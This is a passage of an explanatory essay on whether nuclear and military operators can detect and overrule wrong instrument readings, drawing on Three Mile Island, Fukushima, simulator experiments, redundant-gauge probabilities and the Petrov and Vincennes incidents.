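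The operators had other evidence. The pressure in the loop kept falling, which suggested a leak. But the Kemeny Commission found that the control room made such evidence hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some of the most useful indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never fixed it. In 1978 an operator complained about the control room after an earlier incident, but the company changed nothing.

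The operators could also have stopped the leak without being sure that the relief valve was stuck open, by closing a second valve, called a block valve, on the same pipe. But the emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve didn't mention that the reactor would keep losing water until someone closed the block valve.

After the accident, the NRC told plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room (NRC, *Task II.D*). The resulting rule calls for "direct indication" of valve position (NRC, *References and Guidance*). One way to provide this is to detect the noise of steam rushing through an open valve. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, looked into attaching microphone-like sensors to the valve or the pipe beside it. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* reports that, in tests on six common types of valve, the noise level was 100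 to 1,000 times greater when the valve was open than when it was shut.

Unlike the light, such a sensor gives a reading that changes with the valve's actual position, but that doesn't make it worth having at every reactor. In the BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004), companies with boiling-water reactors told the NRC that separate valve-position indicators had not brought those reactors the expected safety benefit. The companies had an interest in having the requirement dropped, and their reactors differ from the one at Three Mile Island. Still, a more direct reading helps only if operators would otherwise lack the information or misjudge it.

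The light is a good example of what sceptics fear, because an operator who trusted it would leave the leak open. But the sceptical argument also depends on the operator having no independent way to check, and here the falling pressure was one. The operators didn't draw the right conclusion from it while a hundred alarms were going off, which supports the sceptics' weaker claim that operators have less control than people suppose.

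This case does little to weaken the view that operators can control a plant through instruments. People who hold that view never claimed that every indicator light is adequate, and engineers could fix this one with a sensor. Those who attribute control to the whole organisation can add that the fault lay outside the control room, since whoever wired the light knew what it measured and operators at other plants had already seen valves stick.

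The automatic equipment did better than the operators because it didn't use the light. Emergency injection can start on low pressure alone, when pressure in the loop falls from its normal 14,900 kPa or so to below about 11,300 kPa, without any information about where the water is going.

### A full tank above an emptying core

The relief valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank about 2 m across that connects to the loop through a pipe at its bottom. Normally the tank is a little over half full of water, with steam above. Heaters raise the pressure by boiling some of the water, and a cold spray lowers it by condensing some of the steam. The steam also acts as a cushion. If water fills the tank completely, which operators call "going solid", a small change in the amount of water can cause a large change in pressure.

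Operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water was in the whole loop. This works as long as the rest of the loop is full of liquid, because the pressurizer level then rises when the loop gains water and falls when it loses water.

At Three Mile Island, the water level in the pressurizer stopped being a reliable guide to the amount of water in the reactor once the relief valve stuck open. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and steam took its place. Flow towards the open valve carried water up into the pressurizer until it was full. When no more liquid was left to flow in, steam rising through the connecting pipe could keep the water in the pressurizer from draining out. The tank could therefore stay full while the core below it boiled dry.

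The operators saw the level rising and feared that the plant was going solid. They cut the emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute (about 63 litres a second) to less than 100 (about 6 litres a second). For long periods that day, the pumps delivered too little water or none. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal tubes enclosing the fuel failed on about 90 percent of the rods. The hot metal reacted with steam and produced enough hydrogen to burn or explode inside the containment building. The plant still kept in almost all of the radioactive iodine that the fuel released.

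Some investigators later doubted that the tank had been full while most of the loop held steam, and suspected the gauge. It compared the weight of the water in the tank with that of the water in a reference pipe outside it. They suggested that the reference pipe might have boiled dry, that heat might have damaged the transmitters, or that hydrogen might have bubbled out of the water in the pipe. In *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications*, written for the US Department of Energy, Anderson (1986) calculated that none of these faults could have produced the recorded readings.

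Some investigators also doubted the gauge because several of the tank's electric heaters shorted out between four and a half and ten hours into the accident, which they thought could happen only if the tank was empty. Anderson replied that during nearly all of these failures the pumps were sending large amounts of water into the loop, and that the pipe to the tank was far too cool to contain steam. The cause of the failures remained unexplained, but experiments on a scaled-down reactor system and a computer simulation of the first 100 minutes both showed a similar rise in level. Anderson concluded that the gauge was accurate to within about 4 percent of its range, or about 40 cm on a scale of 10 m.

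The reading was probably correct, but the operators misunderstood it. It depended on the water in the tank, and they took it as a measure of the water in the loop, so a more accurate gauge would not have prevented the mistake.

The operators could have discovered their mistake from other readings. If a closed loop is overfilling, its pressure should rise along with the level, but here the level rose while the pressure fell. The panel also displayed the water's temperature, and an operator could have worked out from the temperature and pressure that the water was boiling. Water boils at about 318 °C at 11,000 kPa, but at about 286 °C at 7,000 kPa. As the Kemeny Commission pointed out, nothing on the panel compared the temperature with the boiling point. The operators had to think of doing this themselves and look up the boiling point, when they had no reason to suspect steam.

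### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, on 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting the emergency injection. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident had no serious consequences.

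In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, recalls that all five licensed operators agreed with cutting the injection or went along with it. Babcock & Wilcox had trained them never to let the injection pumps fill the pressurizer, and an operator who did so in the company's certification exam would fail. The rule was sound for a leak from the water-filled part of the loop, which makes level and pressure fall together. Nobody had correctly worked out what would happen if the leak was in the steam at the top of the pressurizer. Even after the crew understood why the level was so high, the reading and their training made them reluctant to turn the injection back on.

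Derivan compares this to learning to drive on a simulator whose makers don't understand ice. Drivers pass only if they steer right when the car skids to the left. On a real icy road, steering that way causes a crash.

Babcock & Wilcox had a chance to notice the problem in November 1977, when an engineer there, Kelly, wrote a memo about how the Davis-Besse operators had stopped the injection. A colleague, Walters, consulted the training department and replied that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. Walters assumed that level and pressure would move in the same direction during a leak, although they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse.

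The Kemeny Commission found other warnings. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to give operators clear instructions not to turn off the injection. The Davis-Besse reactor had been at 9 percent power, so its fuel was giving off much less heat than it would have at full power. The engineer thought that at full power its core would quite possibly have lost its water. An official at the NRC and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants, had separately recognised the danger. None of these warnings led to new instructions for the crew at Three Mile Island.

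Derivan thinks the official investigations blamed the operators for doing what their training required. He suspects, though he admits he is speculating, that the investigators avoided blaming Babcock & Wilcox because of a coming lawsuit. The Kemeny Commission was closer to his view than he acknowledges. It called the operators' action the main thing that turned an incident into a serious accident, but it denied that "operator error" was the fundamental cause and wrote that the regulator, the utility and its suppliers shared the operators' lack of understanding. Derivan's account of the training is convincing, partly because about a dozen operators at two plants made the same decision and thought it was right.

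The operators did what the indicated state called for, which supports sceptics who say that conscientious operators always do this rather than exercise their own judgement. But their response depended on their training as well as the gauge. They had been taught what a high level meant, and with better training they would have kept the pumps running at the same reading. The Davis-Besse crew found the leak with much the same instruments and training, so the equipment didn't fully determine what they did. However, their reactor was at 9 percent power, which gave them more time, and their success doesn't show that most crews would have found the leak at full power.

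To control a plant through instruments, operators need a correct model of the plant as well as readings that depend on the plant's state. At Three Mile Island their model was wrong, which is a more serious problem for defenders of such control than the faulty light. Testing the gauge would not have revealed the error, because the gauge worked. The manufacturer had the same wrong model, so its training couldn't have taught the operators the right one.

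This part of the accident gives the strongest reason to treat control as a property of the whole organisation. Several people at the manufacturer, the regulator and another utility understood the danger in time, but their knowledge didn't change what the operators did. The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety questions without settling them or telling the plants. It would be misleading to say that the organisation knew about the danger when only some of its members did.

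The accident also strongly supports the case for leaving such decisions to automatic systems. According to the Kemeny Commission, leaving the emergency injection on would have prevented the damage to the core, even with the relief valve stuck open. The equipment had started the injection without anyone understanding what was wrong. A design that stopped operators from reducing the flow during the first few hours would have protected the reactor better than they did.

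Automation in general would not necessarily have done better. The operators were applying a rule from their trainers, and a machine could have applied the same rule. The plant's normal control system already added or removed water according to the pressurizer level. If engineers had let that system manage the emergency injection too, it would probably have made the same mistake faster. The emergency pumps did well because their designers had given them a simpler rule, based on low pressure. Somebody would still have had to decide when to turn them down, which would have required knowing how much water was in the loop.

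### Fukushima after the power failed

Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Dai-ichi were running when the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. They shut down automatically, and diesel generators replaced the lost grid power. At Unit 1, two isolation condensers began cooling the reactor. An isolation condenser carries steam from the reactor through pipes in a tank of cool water. The steam condenses in the pipes, and the water runs back to the reactor. The crew had to keep the reactor from cooling faster than 55 °C an hour, so they shut one condenser down and switched the other on and off with a single valve.

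The tsunami flooded the generators and switchboards at Fukushima Dai-ichi, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned. By about 15:50 the crew of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or any other important quantity, according to the Investigation Committee's interim report, *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (2011). The alarms had gone silent, and on the Unit 1 side of the control room only the emergency lights were on. The crew read their emergency procedures by flashlight and found that the procedures were written for use with a working control panel.

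Masao Yoshida, the site's head, ordered staff to restore the level and pressure readings first. The emergency centre and the control rooms had no batteries for this. By late afternoon staff had found four 6-volt batteries in contractors' offices and taken two 12-volt ones out of buses, and either set adds up to the 24 volts a transmitter needs.

Meanwhile, one of Unit 1's level gauges began giving readings again. From 16:42 the crew watched the reading fall by 60 cm in 14 minutes, writing each value and its time on the panel beside the gauge, before it dropped off the scale. The reading was probably about right, and the falling level was a bad sign. But when Yoshida heard that the crew could see a water level again, he withdrew a report to the government that emergency cooling had failed. He reinstated it 17 minutes later, after the crew had lost the reading. At 17:15 engineers in the site's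 emergency centre estimated that the water would reach the top of the fuel in an hour.

A working condenser would have kept the water level from falling as it did. The control-room crew began to suspect that the condenser wasn't working and got a diesel fire pump ready, but nobody in the emergency centre recognised the falling level as a sign that the condenser had stopped working.

A safety circuit had probably stopped the condenser. The circuit monitors the condenser's pipes, and if one breaks, the circuit loses its current and valves close to keep radioactive steam from escaping. When the tsunami cut off the circuit's battery supply, the current was lost and the valves started to close as if a pipe had broken. Two of them seem to have stuck partway when their own power failed.

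The crew could have found out without any instrument whether the isolation condenser was working. When it works, steam roars out of two vents in the wall of the reactor building. But nobody on the shift had ever seen it run, and at first nobody thought to look. At 18:18 two indicator lamps came back on and showed that valves were closed, so the crew opened the valves and went outside to watch for steam. They couldn't see the vents from the door they used, but they saw a little steam above the roof, and then none. They feared that the tank was running dry and that the pipes might burst, so they shut the condenser down again at 18:25.

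The emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi went on believing that Unit 1's isolation condenser was running. The shift supervisor remembered reporting the trouble by telephone, but the person who took the call understood only that the condenser's tank might need more water. The centre was more worried about Unit 2, and that evening it made no effort to collect enough batteries to supply the 120 volts needed to open a relief valve on Unit 1. Without an open relief valve, the crew could not lower the pressure enough for the fire pump to push water in.

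At 21:19 the centre received a new water level reading of 200 mm above the top of the fuel. The reactor had had almost no cooling for more than five and a half hours, yet staff at the site and at TEPCO's headquarters took the reading as a sign that the condenser was working. The Investigation Committee found it hard to believe that the water was that high. If the water had already fallen to the bottom of the fuel, the gauge was reading at least 3.2 m too high.

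Staff at the emergency centre had therefore missed the meaning of a reading that was probably right. They then believed a later reading that matched what they already thought but was almost certainly wrong.

### How the level gauge lost contact with the water

The gauge compares the water pressure in two pipes. One is a reference pipe, which is supposed to stay full and which the reactor's pressure gauge also uses. The other opens into the reactor just below the bottom of the fuel, so its pressure rises and falls with the reactor's water level. A transmitter subtracts the reference pipe's pressure from the other pipe's pressure. The column of water in the reference pipe is normally taller, so the result is negative and becomes more negative as the reactor empties.

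In Unit 1, a difference of −78.53 kPa stands for a level 3,000 mm below the top of the fuel, which is also where the fuel ends. A difference of −1.06 kPa stands for 5,000 mm above the top. The scale thus spreads 8,000 mm over 77.47 kPa, or about 103 mm for each kPa:

indicated level = −3,000 mm + 103.27 × (pressure difference + 78.53)

The Investigation Committee uses the example of a pressure of 90 kPa in the reference pipe and 60 kPa in the other. The difference is −30 kPa, and the gauge shows a water level about 2.01 m above the fuel. If some of the water in the reference pipe boils away and the pressure there falls to 80 kPa, the difference becomes −20 kPa and the gauge shows 3.04 m. The reading has risen by more than a metre, although the amount of water in the reactor has not changed.

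The level gauge is much more sensitive to this loss than the pressure gauge, because its whole range covers less than 80 kPa. It also reads too high, which is more dangerous than reading too low because operators who think they have plenty of water have less reason to add any.

Water boils out of the reference pipe if the containment gets very hot or if the reactor's pressure drops quickly, for instance when a crew opens a relief valve. Both conditions are typical of a severe accident. Neither had occurred before the tsunami, and the Investigation Committee found no reason to doubt the readings from that period.

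The reading can also stop depending on the reactor altogether. Once the water in the reactor falls below the mouth of the lower pipe, any further fall makes no difference to the gauge. If both pipes then boil, each empties back to about the point where it passes through the containment wall. Beyond the wall the pipes are cool, and the remaining water stays put. In Unit 1 the reference pipe passes through the wall 6.9 m higher than the other one, so it holds 6.9 m more water. At 27 °C, and allowing for the steam in the other pipe, that column exerts 67.42 kPa. The gauge then shows

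−3,000 + 103.27 × (−67.42 + 78.53) = −1,853 mm

The reading in this calculation depends on the heights at which two pipes go through a wall, not on the water in the reactor. An operator would conclude that more than 1 m of the 3 m of fuel was still under water, whether the true level was just below the fuel or the vessel was empty.

Something like this seems to have happened at Unit 1, where one gauge stayed close to −1,700 mm from 12:35 on 12 March and a second did the same from 16:45. These readings differ from the calculated one by about 150 mm, possibly because the water in the pipes was slightly warmer or cooler than the temperature used in the calculation.

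Unit 3 provides better evidence that the pipes drained. Its two gauges have pipes that go through the wall at different heights, so if the pipes had drained, the gauges should have settled at −1,744 and −2,223 mm. On 13 and 14 March, one gauge stayed at about −1,800 mm for hours, and the other stayed between about −2,200 and −2,300 mm. When TEPCO later refilled the reference pipes of Units 1 and 2, it found their water far below the proper level. The Investigation Committee still described draining as a likely but unproven explanation.

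A second gauge did not help at Unit 1. The pipes of both gauges passed through the wall at the same difference in height, so both gauges failed in the same way and gave the same wrong reading. A computer that required two channels to agree would have accepted that reading.

### What the Fukushima gauge means for the dispute about control

This gauge comes closest to supporting the sceptics' strong conclusion. With both pipes drained, the reading did not respond to the water level, so an operator could not have used it to control the level. But the crew had other evidence. Pumping water in should have raised the level, and stopping should have lowered it, so a reading that stayed flat for hours was suspicious. On the first evening the crew had already worked out from the falling level that the condenser might have failed, and high radiation at the door of the reactor building suggested the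 same. By then they had lost most of their control over the reactor, largely because they had no electricity to open valves or run pumps, and even perfect gauges would not have restored it.

Defenders of control through instruments can easily explain the failure, since they require the reading to depend on the process, and here it no longer did. But an operator needs to know when a reading has stopped depending on the process, and at Fukushima that required unusual knowledge. Someone who knew that drained pipes give a reading of about −1,853 mm could have treated a steady reading near that value as a warning that the water was probably below the fuel. The Investigation Committee reasoned this way afterwards, with time and complete records. The crew had neither, and there is no sign that anyone had told them the number.

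The control-room crew suspected a problem with the condenser hours before the emergency centre did, although the centre had more engineers and existed to advise them. When the Investigation Committee later asked TEPCO staff whether isolation valves close when the power fails, they all thought so, but nobody in either emergency centre used that knowledge on the day. This is good evidence for Leveson's claim that safety depends on feedback reaching the people who make decisions. It also gives reason to doubt that somebody else in the organisation will notice what the operators miss.

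Fukushima also weakens the strong case for automation that Three Mile Island seemed to provide. The circuit that closed the condenser's valves could not distinguish a dead battery from a broken pipe. Its designers had treated closing as the safe choice, which is reasonable when the danger is a leak of radioactive steam and other equipment can cool the reactor. At Fukushima no other cooling was available, so closing the valves was harmful. A controller that relied on the level gauge could also have stopped adding water too early. If the gauge's reference pipe had lost 10 kPa, the gauge would have read about 1 m too high, and a controller with a target 1 m above the fuel would have stopped when the water had only just reached the top of the fuel.

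It is less clear how much the misleading gauge contributed to the damage at Fukushima's Unit 1 than at Three Mile Island, where the operators could have saved the core by leaving the pumps alone. The Investigation Committee thought it highly possible that the fuel at Unit 1 had begun to come out of the water by 17:50, more than three hours before the false reading of 200 mm at 21:19. A true reading at that time might have made the emergency centre act sooner, but it would have come too late to keep the fuel covered.

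## Whether operators can detect and overrule a wrong reading

Accidents are a poor guide to how often operators catch a wrong reading, because if they catch it in time there is usually no accident to investigate. Sceptics think operators can't check a reading without relying on the equipment that produces it. Defenders of control through instruments think trained operators can, by comparing readings with each other and with a sound model of the plant. The crews at Three Mile Island and Fukushima mostly failed to do this, but they were in the middle of disasters. Researchers have also watched operators on ordinary shifts and given them false readings in simulators.

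### What operators do on ordinary shifts

In the 1990s Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants. One control room was older and almost entirely analogue, and the other was newer and had somewhat more computers. The team found that watching a steady process was more like solving problems, as Roth explained in a talk, *'Finishing the Interface Design'*. Bainbridge had treated it as a test of vigilance, which people fail after about half an hour.

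The panel of a working plant shows many small changes, most of them harmless. According to *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), the hard part is picking out the changes that matter and following them up, rather than spotting a faint sign of trouble on a quiet panel. Operators coped by adapting the control room to make important readings stand out, cut down on meaningless changes, and get information from the displays that the designers hadn't planned to provide. For example, an operator who expects a tank to drain slowly might set an alarm to go off when it is half empty, as a reminder rather than a warning.

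The team also found that operators know their instruments are fallible and show only part of what is going on, so they sometimes leave the control room to look at equipment themselves. They highly value what they see there. Ahmed would say that such an observation isn't better just because it is direct, but it helps as a check because a person's eyes and a pressure transmitter rarely go wrong for the same reason.

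Many plants have field operators, who work out in the plant, check whether the sensors are correct. *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (Kluge, 2014) calls the field operator a "human sensor". *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies* (Carvalho, Santos and Vidal, 2008) gives an example from a large Brazilian plant. During reactor startup, a field operator walking around the plant noticed a leak in an auxiliary tank and telephoned the control room. The reactor would have shut down automatically if the tank's level had dropped too far. No alarm in the control room covered that tank, and its level appeared only on a chart recorder on a side panel.

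Field operators can inspect pumps, valves and tanks, but they can't look at the core, and in an accident radiation may keep them away from much of the rest of the plant. Even in normal work, operators may struggle to tell a real signal from a meaningless one. Carvalho and colleagues watched five crews for about 24 hours during start-ups and shutdowns. Once, instrument tests set off repeated alarms and also blocked some of the equipment that removes heat from the reactor. The reactor operator complained that the crew couldn't tell whether the stoppages came from the test or from a real problem. The crew could silence the alarm only by reaching inside an equipment cabinet, which was against the rules.

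Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, went on to observe 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room. The operators used many of the same strategies, though they carried them out differently. So operators routinely question their instruments. But field studies can't show how many wrong readings operators miss, because an observer in the control room usually has no better way to detect them than the operators do.

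### False readings in a simulator

In a simulator, the experimenter knows the plant's actual state. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) examines what operators would do if an attacker falsified their displays. This has happened at least once, when the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, took over centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site while the control room's displays falsely showed normal operation.

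Two licensed operators, one acting as supervisor, spent three days in a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory, where they faced two kinds of leak. In one, a pair of normally closed valves opened over 20 seconds and locked open, and water at full reactor pressure flowed into a cooling system that wasn't built for it. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The crew faced each leak three times, once with true readings and twice with some readings that falsely looked normal. Adams and colleagues mixed in unrelated faults so the crew wouldn't learn to expect a leak.

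The core had enough cooling in all six runs. The operators rated their workload and their own performance after each run, and neither rating differed significantly between runs with true and false readings. Before anyone told them about the false readings, they remarked on odd indicators in a few runs and joked that one "could be a cyber-attack".

This result is encouraging for defenders of control through instruments, but it comes from only one crew. The simulated plant's automatic safety systems also acted during the runs, and the results don't show how much they contributed to the success. The crew did both runs with true readings on the first day, when they were still having trouble finding the right panels, which may have hidden a difference in workload between those runs and the others. They were also at a disadvantage compared with a real crew, because they had fewer than the usual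 five or so people and nobody played a field operator who could go and look.

The operators told Adams and colleagues that they had spent the first day trying to work out what was wrong with the plant. After that they went back to their usual practice at work of following the procedures, getting the plant into a safe condition and leaving the diagnosis for later. This suggests that a crew can keep a reactor safe without knowing which reading is false, as long as the procedures and the automatic equipment don't depend on that reading. But the crew at Three Mile Island also followed their training, which was wrong.

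Following procedures isn't always enough to handle an emergency. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) analysed 38 simulator runs by crews from two plants, with up to 11 crews from each. One emergency was a leak from the reactor into a connected system, and the other was a loss of the equipment that carries heat away. In a number of cases, crews handled situations that the procedures didn't fully cover, because they had formed their own view of what was happening. The study examined the limits of procedures, not faulty instruments, but an operator also needs to form an independent view of the plant to doubt a reading.

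Crews did much worse with a false reading than with a correct one in an international experiment on a simulator at Halden in Norway. The crews opened a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure and then tried to close it, but it did not close fully. For seven crews, the indicator wrongly showed that the valve was closed, and none of them ordered the block valve shut within the experimenters' five-minute limit. For another seven, the indicator correctly showed that the valve was open, and all of them gave the order in time.

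For those five minutes, the crews' actions depended on the indicator, as the sceptics predicted. Some of the first seven crews might have found the leak with more time, so the result supports the sceptics most strongly for urgent decisions.

### Is it the sensor or the plant?

Noticing that a reading is odd is easier than working out why. If the water level in a tank appears to drop, the tank may be leaking or the gauge may be failing, and these call for different responses. *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010), a review for the NRC, found few studies of whether people can tell such causes apart, and those it found suggested that they have difficulty doing so.

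In one experiment, 44 college students ran a simulated milk pasteuriser in which either the equipment or a sensor might fail. Half had a conventional diagram of the process, and half had a graphical display meant to make relationships between quantities easy to see. Within each half, some had a full set of sensors, while others had fewer and a computer calculated the missing values. Only the students with the graphical display and all the sensors correctly diagnosed more than half the faults. Those with the graphical display and fewer sensors did worst.

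O'Hara and colleagues use a water tank to explain why calculated values are a problem. Suppose water flows in and out of the tank at 10 litres a minute, so the level is steady, but the level gauge starts to drift upwards as if the tank were gaining 2 litres a minute. If the inflow has its own sensor, the display shows 10 in, 10 out and a rising level. These can't all be true unless water is getting in some other way, so the operator has a reason to suspect the gauge. If a computer instead calculates the inflow from the level and the outflow, the display shows 12 in, 10 out and a rising level. These values are consistent, so the operator has no reason to doubt them. The inflow can't serve as a check on the level and outflow because it was calculated from them.

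Graphical displays can also make one bad sensor matter more. In another experiment, a display combined readings from 35 sensors into a single shape representing the plant's steam cycle. When one sensor failed, the shape became physically meaningless. With ordinary gauges, the operator would still have had 34 good readings. O'Hara and colleagues don't recommend giving up such displays, because other research has found that they help operators deal with unexpected events.

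Most of the people in these experiments were students with little training, working with systems far simpler than a reactor, so experienced operators may do better. But real plants can also be harder. *Command and Control*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, describes a leak at a plant that was shut down. A relief valve had stuck open, letting water flow from the reactor's cooling system into a tank. The inflow raised the tank's pressure from about 20 to more than 260 pounds per square inch. This pushed down the float in the tank's level gauge, and its reading fell from 52 percent before the leak to −9 percent.

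The leak had therefore disabled the gauge that should have shown where the water was going. The operators took about three hours to realise that the reactor was losing water, then stopped the leak in ten minutes. By then about 63 tons had escaped. The gauge's reading of 9 percent below empty was a clue, because no tank can be less than empty. An operator can rule out such a reading without any other instrument, but a false reading of 40 percent would have been harder to catch.

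### Choosing what to measure

Operators don't have to wait for readings to come to them. They can call up a different display, ask someone to look at a valve, or change something and see what happens. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, provide a useful way to think about this, although they write about animals and robots rather than control rooms. They distinguish three kinds of control over sensing:

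- Mechanistic control is physically shaping the signal that reaches the sensor. An animal may turn its head, or send out a signal of its own and sense what comes back, as a bat does.
- Strategic control is adjusting what to sense next, or what to attend to, in response to what has come in so far.
- Agentic control is choosing how to sense, even if someone or something else does the sensing.

A reactor operator has less freedom than a bat to move sensors around. Many power reactors have neutron detectors that can travel through the core while the reactor is running, but only along fixed tubes, and most other sensors stay in place. An operator can also actively test the system, much as a bat does with its call, for example by adding water to a tank to check its gauge. Operators have more strategic control, because they can follow up a strange reading by checking related ones.

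Sending a field operator to check a pump is a form of agentic control that Tummala and Hartmann call delegated sensing. It depends on communication between the operator and the person in charge, who can learn less when reports are late or incomplete. At Fukushima, for example, a telephone call left the emergency centre with the wrong idea about the condenser.

The Brazilian crew used a test of this kind during another start-up. At 12.5 percent power, one of the quantities used to keep the reactor within its limits began to swing up and down, and the reactor operator stopped raising the power. An instrument technician recognised the pattern. The flow of water to the steam generators was very low, and at low flow small variations can produce false values.

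This may be because plants calculate flow from the square root of a pressure difference. At 10 percent flow, the pressure difference is only 1 percent of its full value. If the pressure measurement is too high by half a percent of full scale, the flow reading rises from 10 percent to about 12.2 percent, while at full flow it rises only from 100 percent to 100.25 percent.

The technician suggested raising the reactor's power by 5 percent, which would increase the flow and might stop the swings. The supervisor agreed. This was a sensible test if the swings came from the instruments, but if they were real, the crew would have been raising the power of a reactor that was already unsteady. Before operators test a reading by changing how the plant is running, they have to be fairly confident that the change is safe.

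More control over sensing usually helps, but not always. In one experiment that Tummala and Hartmann describe, people recognised shapes by touch better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter had chosen. This suggests that choosing what to sense helps even if someone else carries out the movement. But people did worse at following a maze by touch when they chose the route themselves, perhaps because choosing took some of their attention. A crew has little attention to spare in the first minutes of an accident. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant can change the state of 500 alarms in the first minute and more than 800 in the first two.

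### When several gauges agree

Plants protect themselves against a single bad gauge by installing several and going with the majority. Suppose that each of three gauges is wrong 1 percent of the time, and that they fail independently of each other. The chance that at least two are wrong at once is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 percent. The majority is therefore wrong about a thirtieth as often as a single gauge.

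Now suppose that 5 percent of each gauge's failures have a common cause that affects all three, such as a shared pipe or a calibration mistake. All three are then wrong together 0.05 percent of the time. The remaining independent failures make at least two gauges wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. The total is about 0.08 percent, roughly two-thirds of it from the common cause. Adding two more gauges of the same type would lower the total only to about 0.05 percent, and adding still more would not bring it below that.

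Gauges of the same type can also disagree when none has obviously failed. In *How Accurate Are The Instruments in Nuclear Reactors?*, an interview published by the anti-nuclear group Fairewinds, a former worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama recalled three water-level gauges that sometimes differed by a foot (30 cm) or more. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates a problem the calculation leaves out. Real gauges are rarely just right or wrong, so somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement.

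A gauge that works in a different way protects better against failures with a common cause, but the operator has to know when to believe it. Suppose the plant adds such a gauge, which is also wrong 1 percent of the time. One day the three original gauges show the same reading and the new one shows a different reading. On the figures above, the new gauge is about 20 times more likely to be wrong than the other three are to have failed together, so an operator should normally side with the majority.

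But suppose the operator knows that the containment has been very hot, and that the three original gauges depend on water-filled pipes that can boil dry. If the operator thinks there is an even chance that this has happened to all three, the new gauge is about 100 times more likely to be right than wrong. The operator should now believe the new gauge, even though the four readings are the same as before. A computer that simply counts votes would wrongly choose the reading from the original three.

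Sceptics are right that more readings don't necessarily let an operator check whether one is wrong. Defenders can answer that an operator who knows how the gauges fail can check, at least if there is another gauge that fails differently. The operator has to have learned this beforehand, because the panel doesn't show how its gauges fail.

### Stanislav Petrov and the USS *Vincennes*

One military case shows how much background knowledge can matter when people have only minutes to decide. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker near Moscow when the computers reported that an American missile had been launched, followed by four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. The warning satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missiles.

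In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to start with hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Staff watching the satellites' pictures couldn't see a missile. Ground radar, a separate source of information, showed nothing, but it couldn't detect missiles until they had risen above the horizon. Petrov had to make his report before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He said afterwards that he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even.

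On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

Bode and Watts include the USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 among their case studies of air defence failures. The ship's recordings show that its Aegis combat system was tracking the airliner correctly, so this was not the opposite of Petrov's case, with a crew trusting a machine that was wrong. The airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. One operator had also picked up a military code, which may have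 been an accurate reading but probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

The crew had other information besides the Aegis display. They called the aircraft repeatedly by radio and got no answer. They had a list of scheduled flights, but the airliner had left late, and the sailor who checked the list missed it. They also knew that Iran kept F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and that an Iraqi aircraft had attacked another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before, killing 37 sailors. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS *Sides*, was following the same aircraft and didn't think it was a threat.

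Petrov's background knowledge gave him reason to think the warning might be false. The *Vincennes* crew's background knowledge made an attack seem likely, and they appear to have interpreted the readings to fit that expectation. Independent knowledge therefore does not always help people improve on their instruments, because a strong expectation can also lead them to overrule a correct reading.

We can't tell from these two cases how often either outcome occurs. People know about them because one ended so well and the other so badly, and nobody has counted the warnings that officers correctly believed or the attacks they would have wrongly dismissed. Petrov would have deserved less praise if he disbelieved every alarm, and we can't rule that out from a single night. The cases also differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference mattered. The crew of the *Vincennes* were in a gun battle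 and had to decide whether to fire. Petrov was in a bunker and had to decide what to tell his superiors, who might not have ordered an attack even if he had reported the warning as real. Neither case involved controlling a process for hours, as reactor operators do.

### When an alarm deserves disbelief

Petrov's decision can look like a lucky guess, but there is a good argument for disbelieving an alarm about a very rare event. Suppose that on any given night the chance of a real attack is one in a million. The warning system always detects a real attack, but on a night without one it has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm. Bayes' rule, which shows how to update a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

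0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

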